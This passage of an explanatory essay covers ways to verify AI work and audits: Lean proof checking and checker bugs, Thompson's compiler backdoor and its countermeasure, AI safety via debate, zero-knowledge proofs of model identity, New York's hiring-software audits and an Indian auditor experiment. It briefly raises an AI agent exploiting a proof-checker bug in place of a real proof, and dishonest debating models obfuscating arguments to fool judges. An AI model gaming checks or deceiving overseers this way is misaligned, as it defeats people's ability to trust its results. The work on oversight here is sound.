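Formal proofs apply far more widely than Freivalds's test, which relies on a special feature of matrices. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step is written in a language with exact rules, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Given "everyone on the shortlist holds a licence" and "applicant 212 is on the shortlist", the checker accepts "applicant 212 holds a licence" and rejects "applicant 212 is a good engineer". The proof can come from a person, an opaque model or a program that guesses at random, because the checker rejects any invalid step regardless of its source.

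Formal proofs were of limited use while people had to write them. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since AI tends to write long-winded proofs. Pruning cut another AI-generated proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

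On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities worked through four questions:

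- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?** They used the definition in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement 16 months before the proof came out, so nobody could have bent it to fit the proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
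- **Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how long two independent checkers took to check the proof. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks, run on a different university's computers, that also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it.

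Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude also wrote the checker con-leche. This would be a serious problem if Claude were grading the proof as an automated judge, because a judge may share the mistakes of a system from its own family. It matters much less here because people outside Anthropic wrote other checkers that accepted the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported file and run one of them on it.

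The same method works for software, where the theorem is that a program has a certain property. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. Earlier, verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

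One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Unlike random tests that find no errors, the proof covers every input within that limit. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line version for Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement.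 A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines, and the definitions it depends on were already in a library that experts had checked. Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proved it. A wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, so the proof is real evidence. But this uses the proof to support the statement, when people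 normally need to trust the statement before they can learn anything from the proof.

According to Buzzard's Xena post, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, but in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of the papers answers a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Anyone told that a result "comes with Lean code" should ask which theorem the code proves.

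The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple process on whole numbers. Lean's kernel (the part of Lean that checks proofs) accepted it, and so did a week-old version of another checker, nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof got past the two programs through unrelated bugs. The developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

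Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, wrote about the episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error the main one had missed, and he compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. Two days later de Moura had examples, because an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda had caught every one. People had gone looking for these mistakes, so the examples show what nanoda can catch but not how often anyone has needed it to catch something.

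Independent checkers help only if they don't share bugs, just as a second automated judge helps only if it doesn't miss the same faults. Another checker, lean4lean, shared a bug with Lean's kernel because its author had modelled the affected part closely on the kernel.

Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in how it handles text. This is one reason not to rely on what a program shows on screen. The communities that certified the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy, which contains no code that could interfere with the check.

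### Checking the checker

Bugs of this kind were rare for years. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that in 2026 AI became very good at finding them, and people started to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by proving that a checker works.

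*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker con-leche and a proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a false theorem, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. Mathematicians already rely on set theory for almost everything else.

Lean's own kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which seems to bring back the regress of evaluators. But a false theorem would now get through only if the kernel accepted a faulty proof of consistency, that proof concealed a mistake in con-leche, and the theorem exploited the mistake and also got past nanoda.

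A verified checker can still be less useful than an unverified one. Sutherland records that the version of con-leche that came with Lean in November could not check the 17-million-line proof because it didn't support one of the definitions. A newer version accepted the proof.

Con-leche's proof is about its source code, the text that a programmer writes. The computer runs machine code, which another program, the compiler, produces from that text. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could insert malicious code into programs without leaving any trace in the source code. When his altered compiler compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it altered the copy to do both of these things. Thompson could then restore the compiler's source code to its original state, because the existing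 compiler would pass the alterations on to every later version.

Reading the compiler's machine code is impractical, and a tool for analysing it would also have come from a compiler. David A. Wheeler found a way out, which he described in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005):

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should do what the source code says, although its machine code will look different.
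2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source code, it will be identical to the one produced by compiling that source with a second compiler and then compiling it again with the result. This is because both were compiled from the same source by a program that follows that source. Thompson's alterations would show up as a difference. The second compiler can be slow and can contain a trap of its own, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same trap. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows only that the compiler matches its source code, which someone still has to read.

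Lean's developers use a similar idea. De Moura describes con-ron, a second version of con-leche that is written in the programming language Rust and proved to follow the same checking procedure. Different compilers build the two versions, so a compiler fault would let a false proof through only if it affected both in the same way. Running them on different computers gives similar protection against faulty hardware.

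A correct proof can be very hard to understand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released the proof only as code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but so far it reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians can use the theorem while they work out why it is true. But a proof that a screener followed its rules wouldn't tell someone why it rejected them unless they could also understand the rules.

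### Questioning a stronger party

A formal proof is a finished document. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful prover questions.

You can test whether someone has an ability that you lack. Suppose you can't tell red from green, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If your friend can see a difference, they will always know. If the balls are the same colour, your friend can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

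An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

In the classical theory of interactive proofs, the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces this verifier with a fallible person and the prover with a language model. The aim is what the paper calls verifiability without transparency, in which the person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its content, without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached the answer.

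Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person does the check correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after every passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take. They reject it if any check fails or they run out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

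With Freivalds's test, q is 1/2. For a δ of 1%, a person who never makes mistakes needs seven passed checks, and one who does 90% of the checks correctly needs eight. Mistakes matter more when the claim is true, because a single one can get it rejected. With eight checks at 90% reliability, the person is guaranteed only a 43% chance of accepting a true claim, even if the model answers every question well. At 99% reliability, seven checks are enough, and the guaranteed chance is 93%. It is therefore better to make each check easy, even if that means doing more of them.

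The person can also follow up suspicious answers, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being one of the standard checks. If that chance is one half, the person who never makes mistakes needs 17 passed rounds instead of 7.

The main example in the paper is less convincing than the theorem. A conference organiser tests a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by repeatedly drawing one requirement at random and comparing it with the records. If only one of 100 requirements is broken, the organiser needs 299 draws to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. Checking each requirement once takes 100 checks and would find every conflict, if the organiser makes no mistakes. Random checks save work only when a false claim has to fail a large share of the possible checks, as a wrong matrix product does.

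Zhang and colleagues also tried a related procedure with language models in both roles, using difficult exam questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Nobody has yet shown how reliably people would carry out such checks, because no people took part.

### Debate

Many long arguments have no convenient random check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second model to look for mistakes in them. The two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, experiments have found that judges are more accurate when they hear two models argue than when they question a single model that defends the wrong answer half the time.

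In the original theory, the honest model might need far more computing power than any real model has. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). A task might have a million small steps, some of which need a human judgment, such as whether a document supports a claim. One model writes out all the steps, the other disputes one of them, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent that has done the same work can find a bad step if the first model cheated, and there is none to find if the first model was honest.

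"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that an honest model in a debate needs only about as much computation as the task itself, even against an opponent with vastly more, and that the judge needs only a small, fixed number of human judgments. The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest model and the judge.

The guarantee assumes that someone can write the task out as steps like these. It also treats human judgments as correct by definition, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so if people have the same prejudice at every step, the debate will reproduce it. If their judgments vary, the final answer must not depend too much on small differences between them. This condition may be hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the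 combined verdicts were unreliable.

An honest model may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Its opponent can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. The first model then splits its claim into a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. At least one of these must be false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. If the rules require the opponent to identify a false claim, the dishonest model wins.

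*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's role. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, without having to name a false one. The prover then has to choose an estimate, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round. With the 600-digit number, the prover doesn't know the factors either, so it has no good way to show that a particular estimate is wrong.

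An honest prover can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if its claim has a stable argument. An argument is stable if its conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs a thousand uncertain parts to all be true isn't stable. Blocking obfuscated arguments this way therefore means that some true claims may lose because nobody has a stable argument for them.

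### Proving which model produced a score

An audit is worthless if the vendor shows the auditor one model and sells another. Cryptography can prevent this without revealing the model's weights. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from all the weights. Nobody knows a practical way to change any of the weights and still get the same string.

The auditor then sends the test cases. The vendor runs the model on them and returns the outputs with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced these outputs and reveals nothing else about the weights. The example of the two balls shows how this is possible, because after 20 rounds you know that the colours differ but still don't know which ball is red.

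To make the proof, the vendor writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. Random challenges then test all the equations at once, much as one column of coin tosses tests 100 million entries in Freivalds's method. The auditor can add up the score from the outputs, or the vendor can do the addition inside the proof and keep the individual outputs private.

Making such proofs takes a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported generating a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods are probably faster, but many models are much larger. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 130 billion weights would need up to two and a half hours.

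At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 10,000 of the employer's screening decisions would take 2,500 hours, or 104 days on one machine. The vendor could instead commit to all its decisions as well as to the model, and then prove only 299 decisions that an auditor chooses at random, which would take about 75 hours. If at least 1% of the decisions differed from what the committed model would have decided, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of catching one.

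A valid proof shows that the score belongs to the model, but the score can still be meaningless if the test cases are too easy or their labels are wrong. A vendor that sees the cases in advance could also train the model on them before publishing its commitment, so the auditor should keep them secret until then.

### Decisions that nobody can specify

All these methods need an exact statement to check. An employer can write such statements for parts of its hiring process, for example that its screener never shortlists anyone whose file lacks a required licence, or that an extra year of experience never lowers an applicant's score. Proving them would be easy for a simple points system but probably very hard for a large language model.

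Even then, a proof takes the files as given. It can't show that an applicant who lists a licence actually holds one.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can define a good employee precisely enough for a proof checker. Zhang and colleagues limit their theory to claims with a definite truth value for the same reason. The employer could use a substitute, such as whether someone stays for two years and gets good reviews, but a proof can't establish how long someone will stay, and people sometimes stay because nobody else has offered them a job. Sentencing and child protection raise the same problem, because people disagree about what the decision should achieve as well as about the facts.

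Even properties with exact definitions can conflict. Suppose a screener assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, it shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. This seems fair, because equally qualified people have the same chance in either group. But the shortlist contains 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people from the first group, and 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people from the second. So 89% of the shortlisted applicants from the first group are qualified, compared with 67% from the second, which seems unfair.

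Better engineering wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made the screener almost perfect. If the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified and the screener makes both kinds of mistake, it can't equalise all of these rates at once. A program could check any one of them, but an employer, a court or a legislature has to decide which one matters.

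## A worked case: New York's audits of hiring software

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law lets employers use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has compared how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. A city agency has since reviewed some of these audits, and the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, has reviewed the agency. Outside researchers have also studied the audits.

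| Level | What it could see | What it missed | Who exposed the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Applications | Any unequal treatment of groups | Bias auditors, in part |
| Bias auditor | Data from employers or the vendor | Applicants of unrecorded sex or race, and differences between employers | Outside researchers |
| City agency | Complaints and published audits | Most of the potential violations in 32 companies' audits | State comptroller |
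| State comptroller | The agency's files and the same audits | Which potential violations were real | Nobody so far |
| Outside researchers | Whatever employers publish | Which of the silent employers broke the law | Nobody so far |

### The law and the impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer must have an audit of the tool that is less than a year old and post a summary of it on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and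 up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The auditor's main job is to calculate a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants who advance, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

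If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. Auditors repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool's ratio of 0.84 is above that threshold. Suppose another 40 people applied without giving their sex. The auditor has to report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, only 42 of 140 women advanced, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.60.

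Chance also affects the measured ratio. With only 100 men and 100 women, a ratio of 0.84 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 1.14, so the tool might be treating women much worse than men or slightly better. The rules don't require auditors to publish an interval.

The law also sets no pass mark. In one of the city's own illustrations, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. There are only 12 of them, so the low ratio could be due to chance, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to collect more data, change the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, though someone has to bring a case.

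For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The audit's ratio is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 500 highest scorers, and 350 of them are men, it has selected 7% of the men and 3% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

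Even an accurate ratio is no evidence that the tool chooses the right people, because a tool that shortlisted applicants at random would also have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

### What the bias auditors missed

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

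In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

Missing data can hide other low ratios. In 83% of audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios on the assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, as in the example of the 40 women. On that assumption, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants were instead spread across groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure falls to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as a clean result.

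They recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated applicants whose sex or race is missing. This narrows the range of possible ratios only if we assume something about who those applicants were. Suppose 18 of the 40 advanced. If all 40 were women, the ratio is 0.86. But if the 18 who advanced were men and the 22 who didn't were women, it is back to 0.60.

Pooled data causes a different problem, because it can hide a low ratio at one employer. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. For example, ten employers might each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each, and the tenth advances 50 men and 20 women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.47/0.50, or 0.94, and all ten can post it, though the tenth employer's own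 ratio is 0.40. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. They think that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, probably posted results from the same underlying analyses.

Pooling different jobs can hide differences in the same way, and 62% of the audits didn't identify the job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

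An employer without enough real data may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audits tested the generator rather than the tool. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group. A careful reader could have spotted this error without inside knowledge of the tools, though auditors with greater access might have learned more. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

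### Employers that published nothing

Published audits reveal little about employers that don't publish any. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and others could say that theirs fell outside the law's definition. The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and two other criteria 30% each, but not if the score gets 30% and the others 35% each. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or a violation.

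The published audits probably also overrepresent favourable results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers suspected employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones, since an audit showing bias could be used in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to break Local Law 144 rather than publish such an audit. Fines for a tool used every day could in principle exceed half a million dollars a year, so this advice makes sense mainly if the city is unlikely to impose them.

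The results fit this suspicion but don't prove it. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios Wright's team collected were above 0.8. They also found that most audits had at least one low ratio. The two findings are compatible because the 386 ratios came from only 13 distinct reports. Each report had about 30 ratios on average, so if 4% were low, that is roughly one per report.

### The city agency and the state comptroller

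The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and hadn't received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, summary or notice. But someone who never received a notice usually has no way of knowing that the employer used a tool, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are following the law.

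The comptroller's office published its audit of DCWP in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the state auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. This works like a planted fault, since the auditors knew where each call should have gone. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, and they never reached DCWP. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story, reports two complaints in the two-year audit period. Even if both came by phone and the hotline misrouted three quarters of all such calls, that suggests only about eight callers. Misrouting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why there were so few complaints.

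The state auditors also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so it could have done better without any new expertise.

Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and carried out the ones with the apparently duplicated results. They say the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. They also say DCWP took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University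 and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The gap between one and 17 is more worrying because DCWP was checking companies that outsiders had already found and that had at least published an audit. Its review left out employers that had published none. The state auditors went further and searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found.

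The last refusal leaves the comptroller's own accuracy untested. The 17 are potential violations, and some may have innocent explanations. When two evaluators disagree this much about the same documents, somebody should determine the right answer for each case. Here, that would mean asking up to 32 companies for their records.

### Whether the upper levels improved the first

DCWP has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plans for AI emphasised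 enforcing existing laws. A council bill from May would add an office for AI complaints inside DCWP. Hoodline says the office could recommend penalties but not impose them.

So the upper levels have probably improved the agency, or at least its procedures and its reasons to act. There is much less evidence that they have made hiring tools fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024, and almost all of those used the same auditor and the same type of data as before. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from a better tool or from different applicants.

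Local Law 144's clearest effect on hiring tools was that some employers stopped using them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that they did so even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. If recruiters now read the résumés, they may be more biased than the tools were, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

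The law's main weakness is that it doesn't require employers to change a tool that produces a bad result. The researchers can show that a ratio is unreliable, and the comptroller can show that DCWP overlooked it, but an employer that properly publishes an accurate ratio of 0.40 has met the audit requirement. A pass mark of 0.8 wouldn't be enough under the current pooling rules, because that employer could combine its data with that of the other nine and post 0.94.

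## Choosing, paying and inspecting auditors

Auditors of hiring software in New York work for the employers and vendors whose tools they check. The law requires a new audit every year, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

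Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, nobody could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 to carry out at a textile plant, the most common kind. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

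The researchers left about half the plants under this system. For the other half, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
3. They had staff from independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called backchecks.
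4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks (the top half) earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system. The auditors at these plants had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found a true share of 55.7%, so about 29% of the readings were falsely compliant. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low.

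The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191, still far above the limit of 30. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average fall also depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping those readings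 reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Increasing government inspections had less effect. A separate project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes doubling official inspections at some plants from two to four a year. The preliminary analysis found no significant effect on pollution, though the estimate was a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible.

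### Why nobody knows which change worked

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they applied all four together. They also doubt that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the backchecks. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and still take bribes. An auditor whom nobody can dismiss will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

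The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers attribute the jump to the bonus, which is the most likely explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. They also found that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at one of their plants.

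If each visit has a 20% chance of being backchecked, an auditor who makes 15 visits has about a 96% chance of at least one backcheck (1 − 0.8¹⁵). Backchecks also serve the same purpose as Rahman's planted violations. Real pollution varies too much for an auditor to guess the reading, so nobody has to create a violation.

The backcheckers could have been dishonest too, but the colleges that did the backchecks never audited plants of this kind for a fee, so they had no clients to please. Their readings also didn't cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did.

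### How far the result carries over to AI

Most of the reform would be easy to apply to narrow audits. A city could assign each employer an auditor from an approved list, pay the auditors from a fund that all employers contribute to, and have a university recalculate one audit in five from the raw data. The state comptroller's staff came close to this kind of check when they re-examined New York audits, but they worked from the published audits rather than the companies' records.

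The reform is harder to copy for broader questions, such as whether a model is safe. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and did it properly when they had a financial incentive to, so their problem was the regress of incentives. AI evaluators often face the regress of knowledge as well, because they lack an agreed way to measure what matters. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she has to help every client define what a good result would be. If a backchecker then gets a different answer, the first evaluator may have been dishonest or may have used a different definition.

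A backcheck also has to test the same thing as the audit. A plant changes little in ten days, but a developer can replace a model overnight, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the audited version. Random assignment would probably help less than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so evaluators would meet the same developers repeatedly and might hope to sell them other services.

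The other requirement is a regulator that acts on what it learns. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once for violations, so an accurate report was a real threat to a dirty plant. New York's hiring law poses no such threat, because an employer can publish a terrible impact ratio and continue as before.

### Inspecting financial auditors

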